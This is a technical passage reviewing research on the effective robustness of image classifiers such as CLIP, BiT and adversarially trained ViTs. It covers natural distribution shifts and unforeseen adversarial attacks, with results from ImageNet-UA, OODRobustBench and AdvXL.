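Adding a second predictor raised R² from 0.22 to 0.98 across 107 models. A second predictor always improves the fit to the data used for fitting, but one extra weight could hardly improve it this much unless it captured a real relationship. A stronger objection is that the fit includes the web-trained models, which pulls the plane towards them.

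Models that were not used in the fit are a better test. For OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, the average surplus fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, and on ImageNet-R it fell from 39.8 to 7.5. For SLIP, which combines CLIP training with self-supervision, the surplus fell from 10.6 points to 3.2. For WiSE-FT in the LAION group, which averages the parameters of a CLIP network before and after fine-tuning, it fell from 8.3 to 4.7. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about SLIP or WiSE-FT, because both methods may change what counts as the model's training data.

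The overall finding is that zero-shot CLIP models have about the same effective robustness as ordinary classifiers once both clean accuracies are taken into account. On this account, CLIP does well on sketches because it is good at a wider range of images, which its accuracy on ordinary web pictures already shows. Someone who needs to classify sketches should still prefer the CLIP ResNet-101 to the ordinary one.

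The method has several limits, most of which Shi and colleagues point out themselves:

- The tester must know what every model was trained on. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training set, so nobody outside the company can draw a matching test set from it.
- The clean test sets must be fairly similar to each other compared with the changed conditions. It is unclear how to compare models whose training data are very different.
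- For a model trained on billions of web images, a set of sketches may no longer be a change of conditions at all.
- Accuracy must follow a line within each group of models. Shi and colleagues left out ImageNet-A for this reason.
- For models that share one training set, the two methods can rank models differently, so a tester should look at both.

The exclusion of ImageNet-A suggests that the method may not work for attacks, because attackers, like the creators of ImageNet-A, choose images for the errors they cause.

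### What fine-tuning does to the surplus

Most studies measure effective robustness only after training has finished. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* instead measures it after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Its main models are BiT networks, ResNets that Google pretrained on ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-21K or its internal JFT collection.

During fine-tuning on ImageNet, networks pretrained on JFT became more accurate on ImageNetV2 than their ImageNet accuracy predicted. This surplus rose to a peak and then vanished by the end of training, though some surplus remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks that started from random parameters had no significant surplus at any point. Larger networks had higher peaks. When networks were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, more pretraining images also raised the peak, up to a plateau that may reflect the fixed number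 of pretraining steps.

The paper also includes a zero-shot version of BiT, made by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's. Its ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower than CLIP's, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was the same. BiT was trained on labels rather than captions, so language training isn't necessary for this much effective robustness, and skipping the ImageNet training seems to matter more.

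The surplus may disappear because fine-tuning destroys some useful general ability, or because ImageNet accuracy understated the model's ability before fine-tuning and measures it fairly afterward. The second explanation fits the ImageNetV2 results well. BiT's accuracy there kept rising while its surplus shrank, because its ImageNet accuracy rose faster. CLIP's result on ImageNet-R is different because the adapted model's accuracy itself fell by 4.7 points.

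Halfway through fine-tuning, a large pretrained model can be more robust than its clean accuracy predicts, then lose that extra robustness by the end, even though its pretraining data is the same. The stage of fine-tuning is therefore another setting for testers to fix in advance.

### Which failures pretraining can repair

The surplus also depends on the type of change. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) compared 55 pretrained and fine-tuned models with 78 trained from scratch on ImageNet. Some of the pretrained models had a substantial surplus on ImageNet Sketch, but the highest surplus on ImageNetV2 was 1.8 points, even though the largest model had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-text pairs.

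"Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You" gives the rule of thumb that "pre-training can help mitigate poor extrapolation but not dataset biases". Poor extrapolation means failing on something absent from the fine-tuning data, such as night scenes when all the training photos show daylight. A dataset bias is a misleading pattern within that data. If 90% of the cats in the photos are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, a model may learn to use the setting to tell them apart, and pretraining won't prevent that.

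The argument starts with logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the features are shape and tint, and every fine-tuning image has a tint of zero. Training adjusts a weight in proportion to its feature, so the tint weight never moves from its starting value. The shape weight ends up at the value that best fits the fine-tuning data, wherever it started. In general, the final weights are

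ŵ = w* + w₀

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data and w₀ is the part of the starting weights that the data never touches. Pretraining can change only w₀. It can give the model a sensible response to tint, but it has no influence on what the model learns about shape.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in vision transformers. They altered ImageNet in four ways and fine-tuned CLIP and another pretrained network on the altered data. The pretrained networks were clearly more robust than their clean accuracy predicted when the test images had unfamiliar tints or were upside down. They had almost no such advantage when a tint associated with certain classes in training was no longer associated with them, or when only the class frequencies changed.

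### Why these gains may not survive an attacker

The rule of thumb doesn't guarantee that pretraining will help against optimised snowflakes, even though they are absent from the fine-tuning data. The attacker searches for whichever change causes an error most easily, including changes to features that the model learned to rely on during fine-tuning.

The shape-and-tint classifier illustrates the difference, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not study attackers. Suppose the shape weight is 2 and an image has a shape value of 1 and no tint, so its score is 2. The label changes if the score falls below zero. The tint weight might be 1.5 in a network with a random start and zero in one with good pretraining.

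| Start | Tint needed to change the label | Smallest L2 change that an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random (tint weight 1.5) | 1.33 | 2 / √(2² + 1.5²) = 0.8 |
| Pretrained (tint weight 0) | No tint is enough | 2 / 2 = 1.0 |

Pretraining has made the classifier immune to tint of any strength, but an attacker can still succeed by altering the shape, which takes a change only 25% larger than before. No starting weights could raise the required change above 1.0, because the fine-tuning data alone determines the shape weight. Deep networks are far more complicated, but in them too, removing one weakness can help greatly against a natural change that exploits it and only a little against an attacker who can choose another.

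Web data also can't contain the images an attacker will optimise against a model, because those depend on the parameters of the finished network. A large collection does include real snow, sketches and badly compressed photos, which makes such images less unusual for a model trained on it.

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024) take a similar view of the literature in *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They say that more data has improved many kinds of natural robustness, but that the trend does not seem to extend to adversarial attacks.

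### CLIP under small pixel changes

Undefended CLIP has almost no resistance to white-box Lp attacks. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, ran ten-step PGD on a zero-shot CLIP model. With perturbations of up to 1/255, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.7% to 1.2%. Averaged over 16 datasets, it fell from 61.5% to 2.7% at 1/255 and to 0.09% at 4/255. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports 0.00% accuracy at 4/255 on datasets of flowers, cars and aircraft. A larger version, CLIP-L/14, does no better on ImageNet. Its accuracy falls from 69.9% to 0.6% under an attack in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026).

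CLIP's accuracy under attack is so close to zero in these results that a better search for attacks could not lower it much. But we also can't tell from scores this low whether CLIP is more or less robust than its clean accuracy predicts. The eight ImageNet-1K networks that Bhojanapalli and colleagues attacked at 1/255 kept between 2.0% and 17.2% accuracy. CLIP scored below all of them, but they also had much higher clean accuracy.

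Models are easier to compare under weaker attacks. Wang and colleagues tested CLIP and ImageNet models of the same design on 1,000 ImageNet images, using NES, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. They limited perturbations to 8/255.

| Network | Clean: ImageNet model | Clean: CLIP | Under NES: ImageNet model | Under NES: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 59.9% | 57.9% | 30.5% |
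| ResNet-101 | 76.2% | 62.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7% | 63.4% | 72.0% | 41.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2% | 66.9% | 75.5% | 42.8% |

CLIP trails the ordinary models by 14 to 17 points on clean images and by 21 to 33 under attack. The ResNet rows are the fairer comparison because the ordinary ViTs in the table may also have had extra training data. Wang and colleagues describe those ViTs as trained on ImageNet-1K, but other studies report 76% to 78% clean accuracy for ViT-B/16 trained on that dataset alone, and about 84% after ImageNet-21k pretraining.

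Even for the ResNets, the wider gap does not prove a shortfall, because accuracy under attack often falls faster than clean accuracy, and the comparison has no ImageNet-trained models with 60% clean accuracy to show what gap would be normal. Wang and colleagues found that, across all their attacks and artificial changes, CLIP's effective robustness was comparable to that of ordinary models, while its actual accuracy was considerably lower. On natural images, the same CLIP models had much higher effective robustness than ordinary models. If ImageNet accuracy understates CLIP's ability, it should also inflate CLIP's effective robustness on the attacks and artificial changes, yet CLIP shows no clear advantage there.

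The result depends on the attack. When Wang and colleagues made adversarial images on a substitute network with an iterative attack, the CLIP ResNet-101 kept 56.7% and the ordinary one 51.7%. The substitute may have resembled the ordinary network more than it resembled the CLIP one, which would make its adversarial images transfer better to the ordinary network.

Writing the name of another class on an image can also mislead CLIP, because it learned to connect pictures with words. ImageNet models largely lack this weakness. Wang and colleagues printed a randomly chosen wrong class name at eight places on each ImageNet test image. The ordinary ResNet-50 still labelled 68.7% of the images correctly, while CLIP with the same design labelled only 22.6% correctly. CLIP gave the printed label for 40.4% of the images, compared with 0.03% for the ordinary network. The attack requires only adding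 text, without gradients or optimisation. None of the eight core ImageNet-UA attacks adds words, so a model with a good UA2 could still have this weakness.

### CLIP on ImageNet-UA

Kaufmann and colleagues ran the 2023 suite on a CLIP model, ViT-L/14. They published its results only in bar charts without numbers, so its exact UA2 is not available. They call DINOv2 the best performer on the benchmark, so CLIP's score is at most DINOv2's 27.7.

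That upper limit leaves open whether CLIP is more robust than predicted. A UA2 of 20 would exceed both predictions for CLIP, 2.2 and 15.2, while a UA2 of 10 would exceed only the lower one. The paper's list of models identifies the CLIP network but not how it was turned into an ImageNet classifier, and we would need that detail to interpret even an exact score. The near-zero Lp results don't answer the question either, since ConvNeXt-V2-large scores 0.0% under the L∞ attack and still has a UA2 of 19.2.

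Nobody appears to have applied the two-test-set method to UA2 or any other suite of unforeseen attacks. Running the eight attacks once on each of the 107 models in the LAION comparison would take 856 runs, many of them wasted. Shi and colleagues kept every model with at least 5% ImageNet accuracy, but the UA2 line predicts a score of only about 0.2 for a model with 60%. Most of their models would probably score close to zero at medium strength, so a plane fitted to those scores would be useless. The tester would need more accurate models or much smaller distortions, and would have to check that accuracy under attack follows a line within each group.

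A simpler comparison, already possible, is to give CLIP a linear head trained on ImageNet-1K, run the eight attacks on both that version and the zero-shot one, and compare each UA2 with the prediction for that version's clean accuracy. The linear-head result deserves more weight because ImageNet accuracy is a fairer measure of a model trained on ImageNet labels. If the best CLIP model with a linear head had a UA2 well above 15, and the result held up under a stronger search, its surplus could be compared with DINOv2's on roughly equal terms. A surplus in the zero-shot version alone could come entirely from the choice of clean test set.

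## When the large model is also adversarially trained

The pretrained models discussed so far were undefended. Among them, DINOv2 had the largest surplus over the prediction from clean accuracy, at 9.7 points. Adversarial training can produce a surplus twice that size. Kaufmann and colleagues attacked two mid-sized networks that had been adversarially trained with L∞ perturbations at 4/255, though one of their tables gives 8/255 for the ConvNeXt. The predictions below come from the UA2 line fitted to undefended models.

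| Model | Clean accuracy | UA2 | Predicted UA2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 1.6 | 2.2 | −0.6 |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ adversarial training | 76.1% | 22.3 | 2.2 | +20.1 |
| ViT-base, L∞ adversarial training | 76.8% | 25.8 | 2.5 | +23.3 |

The ViT-base's raw UA2 is just below DINOv2's (27.7) and well above that of the ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-22K (19.2), although both of those models have about ten points more clean accuracy. Failed attack searches, which may have inflated DINOv2's score, are probably also less of a problem for the adversarially trained networks, since AutoAttack's stronger search barely changed the L∞ result of an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

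Part of the gap between the first two rows comes from the network design. Without adversarial training, a ConvNeXt of the same size has 83.8% clean accuracy and a UA2 of 9.7, so adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy by 7.7 points and raised its UA2 by 12.6 points. For a ResNet-50, adversarial training at 4/255 lowered clean accuracy by 12.2 points and raised UA2 by only 6.3.

The gain is also uneven across the eight attacks:

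| Attack | ResNet-50, ordinary | ConvNeXt-base, defended | ViT-base, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0% | 39.0% | 52.6% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 47.9% | 47.2% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 30.2% | 27.1% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 23.8% | 26.3% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 12.9% | 13.8% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 12.8% | 19.5% |
| Pixel | 0.3% | 9.7% | 11.9% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 2.5% | 8.1% |

The JPEG, Wood and Snow attacks account for two thirds of the ConvNeXt's lead over the ResNet-50. The defended ViT-base also beats DINOv2 on those three attacks, but DINOv2 is ahead on the other five. Large-scale pretraining and adversarial training may therefore protect against partly different attacks, which is a reason to try combining them.

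### Why clean accuracy stops being the right predictor

Among undefended models, clean accuracy and UA2 tend to rise together. In adversarial training, the developer also chooses how strong the training attacks are, and stronger ones usually push the two scores in opposite directions. Kaufmann and colleagues trained one design at several strengths:

| ResNet-50 training | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
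| Ordinary | 76.1% | 1.6 |
| L2, ε = 1 | 69.1% | 6.4 |
| L2, ε = 3 | 62.8% | 12.2 |
| L2, ε = 5 | 56.1% | 13.9 |
| L∞, ε = 2/255 | 69.1% | 6.4 |
| L∞, ε = 4/255 | 63.9% | 7.9 |
| L∞, ε = 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0 |

A line fitted to these seven networks would slope downwards, so predictions from clean accuracy would be misleading here.

The natural replacement is accuracy under the kind of attack used in training, usually L∞. A developer who trains against L∞ attacks expects L∞ robustness, and what remains to be explained is any protection against other attacks beyond what usually comes with it. The formula for effective robustness keeps its form, with a different input:

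effective robustness = accuracy under unforeseen attacks − β(accuracy under the training attack)

The curve β must be fitted only to adversarially trained models. Most undefended models score zero under L∞ attacks regardless of their UA2, so they can't be used to estimate its slope.

Kaufmann and colleagues report that Lp robustness correlates with UA2 among adversarially trained models, but give no coefficient. A straight line fitted to the four such models in their main results rises by about 0.54 points of UA2 per point of L∞ accuracy, though individual models' UA2 differs from the line by up to four points. For instance, the L2-trained ResNet-50 has lower L∞ accuracy than the L∞-trained one (34.1% against 38.9%) but a higher UA2 (13.9 against 10.0).

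### OODRobustBench: hundreds of defended models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied a much larger set of models in *OODRobustBench*. They collected or trained 706 models, nearly all adversarially trained: 396 on CIFAR-10 against L∞ attacks, 239 on CIFAR-10 against L2 attacks, and 56 on ImageNet against L∞ attacks at 4/255. After they removed clearly inferior models, 557 remained.

Each model faced six unforeseen attacks. Two are Lp attacks that differ from the training attack in size or type. For the ImageNet models these are L∞ at 8/255 and L2 at 1. The other four are non-Lp:

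- PPGD and LPA limit a perceptual distance, which is an estimate of how different two images look to a person.
- ReColor changes the colours.
- StAdv warps the image, and is the attack from which Kaufmann's team adapted Elastic.

The benchmark leaves out the other ImageNet-UA attacks because of their computing cost, so its results are not UA2 scores.

For the ImageNet models, the published figures imply this line:

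average accuracy under the six attacks = 0.557 × (L∞ accuracy at 4/255) − 3.6

An adversarially trained ResNet-152 has 43.6% L∞ accuracy, so the line predicts an average accuracy of 0.557 × 43.6 − 3.6 = 20.7% on the unforeseen attacks. The model scores 17.2%, an effective robustness of −3.5 points. A model with perfect L∞ accuracy would average only about 52% on these attacks if the line continued that far.

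The line fits the average much better than it fits some of the attacks. A 2023 draft of the paper gives the R² for each one:

| Attack | ImageNet, L∞-trained | CIFAR-10, L∞-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all six | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| L∞, larger size | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| L2 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| ReColor | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| PPGD | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| StAdv | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| LPA | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The average looks predictable partly because two of the six attacks closely resemble the training attack. For warping, L∞ accuracy explains about half of the variation among ImageNet models and a tenth among CIFAR-10 models. Li and colleagues conclude that Lp robustness correlates poorly with non-Lp robustness. A tester should fit a separate line for each attack where possible and expect large prediction errors for non-Lp attacks.

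### What extra data and larger networks added

Extra training data raised robustness to both the training attack and the unforeseen attacks, in roughly the proportion the line predicts. Larger networks were often less robust to the unforeseen attacks than the line predicts.

| Network | L∞ accuracy | Unforeseen attacks | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16** | | | |
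| No extra data | 57.2% | 29.4% | −2.2 |
| Extra generated images | 66.2% | 33.7% | −2.1 |
| Extra real images | 66.0% | 34.0% | −1.7 |
| **ImageNet, ResNet** | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 32.0% | 13.7% | −0.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 39.8% | 16.8% | −1.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 43.6% | 17.2% | −3.5 |
| **ImageNet, ConvNeXt with ConvStem** | | | |
| Small | 52.7% | 26.9% | +1.1 |
| Base | 56.2% | 27.9% | +0.2 |
| Large | 57.8% | 28.0% | −0.6 |

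Training on extra real images raised the WideResNet's L∞ accuracy by 8.8 points and its accuracy against unforeseen attacks by 4.6 points, but its effective robustness by only half a point. This is the benchmark's clearest result on the effect of more data, although it comes from one architecture on small images.

The largest ConvNeXt in the table is 5.2 points better than the smallest against L∞ attacks but only 1.1 points better against the unforeseen ones. Not every family shows this pattern. In another set of adversarially trained ImageNet models in the benchmark, from Liu and colleagues, the base-sized Swin is about 0.7 points below the line and the large one is 0.2 points above it. The base-sized ConvNeXt is about 0.6 points below the line and the large one is 1.0 point above it.

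Network design matters about as much. The ViT-B from Liu's team is 1.0 point above the line, and four ViTs from another group are 2 to 3 points above it. The UA2 results show the same pattern. The defended ViT-base scores 3.5 points higher on UA2 than the defended ConvNeXt-base, despite slightly lower L∞ accuracy. A large defended ViT could therefore score above a line fitted mostly to convolutional networks even if its scale contributed nothing.

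Li and colleagues also list unsupervised representation learning, a form of pretraining without labels, among the techniques with limited or no benefit. Changes to adversarial training itself helped far more. On CIFAR-10, variation regularization, which penalises large differences in a network's features between attacked versions of an image, had an effective robustness of +6.6 points. Hypersphere embedding, which normalises the features and weights of the final layer, reached +16.2. It had almost the same L∞ accuracy as ordinary adversarial training on a network of the same design (53.8% versus 53.5%), but scored much higher on the unforeseen attacks (46.2% versus 27.9%). Normalising the final layer also changes the scale of the class scores, which can weaken an attack's search, so a gain this large needs the checks for failed attacks before anyone relies on it.

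### Adversarial training on a billion images

The extra datasets in that benchmark are small compared with CLIP's training data. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a method they call AdvXL to adversarially train networks with up to a billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web images.

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because every training image needs its own attack. AdvXL reduces this by splitting training into two stages. In the long first stage, the network learns from images shrunk to 112 pixels or less, mostly with a single PGD step per image. In the short second stage, it learns from images 224 pixels wide, with three steps per image. Web images have no class labels, so a frozen CLIP text network turns each caption into a list of numbers, and the attack tries to move the image's list away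 from the caption's.

Most rows in the next table change more than one variable at once. The attack is 20-step PGD, and the third column counts the training images processed across both stages, including repeats.

| Network | Training data | Images processed | Clean accuracy | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 0.29 billion | 73.4% | 53.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 0.29 billion | 75.0% | 55.0% |
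| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K | 0.29 billion | 76.7% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | plus ImageNet-21k | 0.29 billion | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | plus ImageNet-21k | 0.83 billion | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | plus ImageNet-21k | 0.83 billion | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | plus LAION-400M | 2.6 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | plus DataComp-1B | 5.2 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

The second and fourth rows show the effect of the dataset. With the same network and the same amount of training, using about ten times as many distinct images added 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.1 points under attack. Training for longer on the larger dataset added another 2.2 points under attack. Wang and colleagues found diminishing gains from longer training on ImageNet-1K alone, so a large dataset seems to help partly by making longer training worthwhile. The benefit of a larger model also depended on the data.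 Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H did not improve robustness on ImageNet-1K but added 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K.

Clean accuracy and robustness mostly rise together here, unlike in the ResNet-50 table. All of these networks were trained against attacks of about the same strength, so the results don't reflect the trade-off between them that comes from training against a stronger attack.

A one-point effect is small compared with the effects of ordinary design choices. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* found that replacing a network's first layer with a short stack of convolutions, called a ConvStem, had a significant effect. In the OODRobustBench results, the ViT-B with a ConvStem has 54.9% L∞ accuracy, compared with 48.3% for the one without. Its accuracy under the unforeseen attacks is also higher, at 29.0% compared with 26.3%.

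### Attacks that AdvXL did not train against

AdvXL trains only against L∞ attacks, so its L2 and L1 results are a mild test of robustness to unforeseen attacks. Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet validation images, with perturbation sizes of 4/255 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 75 for L1. The earlier model in this table had the best previous L2 and L1 results.

| Model | Clean accuracy | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
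|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem, 336-pixel images | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14, DataComp-1B | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |
| Difference | +5.7 | +11.6 | +14.2 | +12.9 |

AdvXL's L2 and L1 gains are slightly larger than its L∞ gain. In lines fitted to the five earlier models with complete results on 224-pixel images, each extra point of L∞ accuracy goes with 0.99 points of L2 accuracy and 1.01 points of L1 accuracy. From AdvXL's 11.6-point L∞ gain, we would therefore expect gains of about 11.5 points on L2 and 11.7 on L1. The actual gains are larger by 2.7 and 1.2 points. These differences are too small to be evidence of an extra benefit from scale, because the slopes depend heavily on one weak model and the earlier models are mostly convolutional.

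Image resolution could easily have distorted this comparison. When the same ConvNeXt-L processes images 224 pixels wide instead of 336, its L∞ accuracy is only 1.7 points lower, but its L2 accuracy drops from 56.2% to 47.0% and its L1 accuracy from 33.8% to 22.2%. This is probably because the larger image has 2.25 times as many pixels, so an attacker who spreads a fixed L2 distance evenly over them changes each value by a third less. Measured against the 224-pixel result, AdvXL's L2 gain would be 23.4 points.

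Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended large-scale adversarial training and again reports Lp results. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% under AutoAttack on ImageNet-1K by using more generated images, half a point more than AdvXL. Reaching that level apparently doesn't require a billion web photos, although an image generator must itself be trained on real pictures. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes a CLIP model trained adversarially throughout its pretraining on DataComp-1B, mainly with a perturbation limit of 4/255. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses AdvXL networks as the vision part of language models that accept images, and compares them under L∞ attacks.

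### Pretrained weights or more data during adversarial training

"Pretraining plus adversarial training" can mean two procedures. In one, a developer adversarially trains an ordinarily pretrained network on ImageNet-1K, so the large dataset affects only the starting weights. AdvXL instead trains the network from the start on attacked versions of the large dataset's images, so the dataset also affects what the network learns about attacks.

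There is stronger evidence for an effect on L∞ robustness when the large dataset is used in adversarial training, as in AdvXL's matched pair. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* found no additional benefit from starting with ImageNet-21k weights. The two studies used different networks and recipes, so a direct test would need one network trained in four ways: with and without ordinary pretraining on the large dataset, and with and without that dataset during adversarial training. Compute totals can hide the difference between these uses of the dataset, because Wang's team left out pretraining compute when they listed models that started from pretrained weights.

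### More data and non-Lp attacks

The closest test of whether more adversarial training data helps against the ImageNet-UA attacks uses CIFAR-10. Kaufmann and colleagues adapted the attacks to that dataset and tested WideResNet-28-10 networks adversarially trained with and without 50 million generated images, a thousand times the size of the original training set.

| Training images | L∞ training size | Clean accuracy | UA2 on CIFAR-10 |
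|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 84.3% | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-10, with PixMix | 4/255 | 91.4% | 45.1 |
| 50 million generated images | 4/255 | 92.4% | 51.5 |

At the same training size, using generated images is associated with a UA2 14.2 points higher. Some of that difference may come from the training method, since the first three networks used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, and the fourth may not have. PixMix, an augmentation that blends training images with patterns such as fractals, added 7.8 points without enlarging the dataset.

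Kaufmann's team does not list these networks' L∞ accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the gain L∞ accuracy would predict. Li and colleagues tested a network of the same design, also trained with generated images, at 8/255. It had 67.3% L∞ accuracy and scored 35.2% on their six attacks, about a point below their CIFAR-10 line. On those attacks, the generated images gave no more protection than the higher L∞ accuracy predicts. The result could differ on the UA2 attacks, because L∞ accuracy poorly predicts robustness to several non-Lp attacks.

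Nobody appears to have published UA2 scores for AdvXL or the later large-scale models. If the largest AdvXL network followed the OODRobustBench line, its 71.0% L∞ accuracy would give it an average of about 36% on those six attacks. The rough line through Kaufmann's four defended models predicts a UA2 of about 31. Both estimates extrapolate by more than ten points of L∞ accuracy. It would be most useful to test the two ViT-L/16s that differ only in whether they trained on ImageNet-21k. Running the eight attacks at three sizes on both would take 48 runs. Comparing each network's UA2 with the one predicted from its L∞ accuracy would show whether the extra images help against attacks the networks never trained on.
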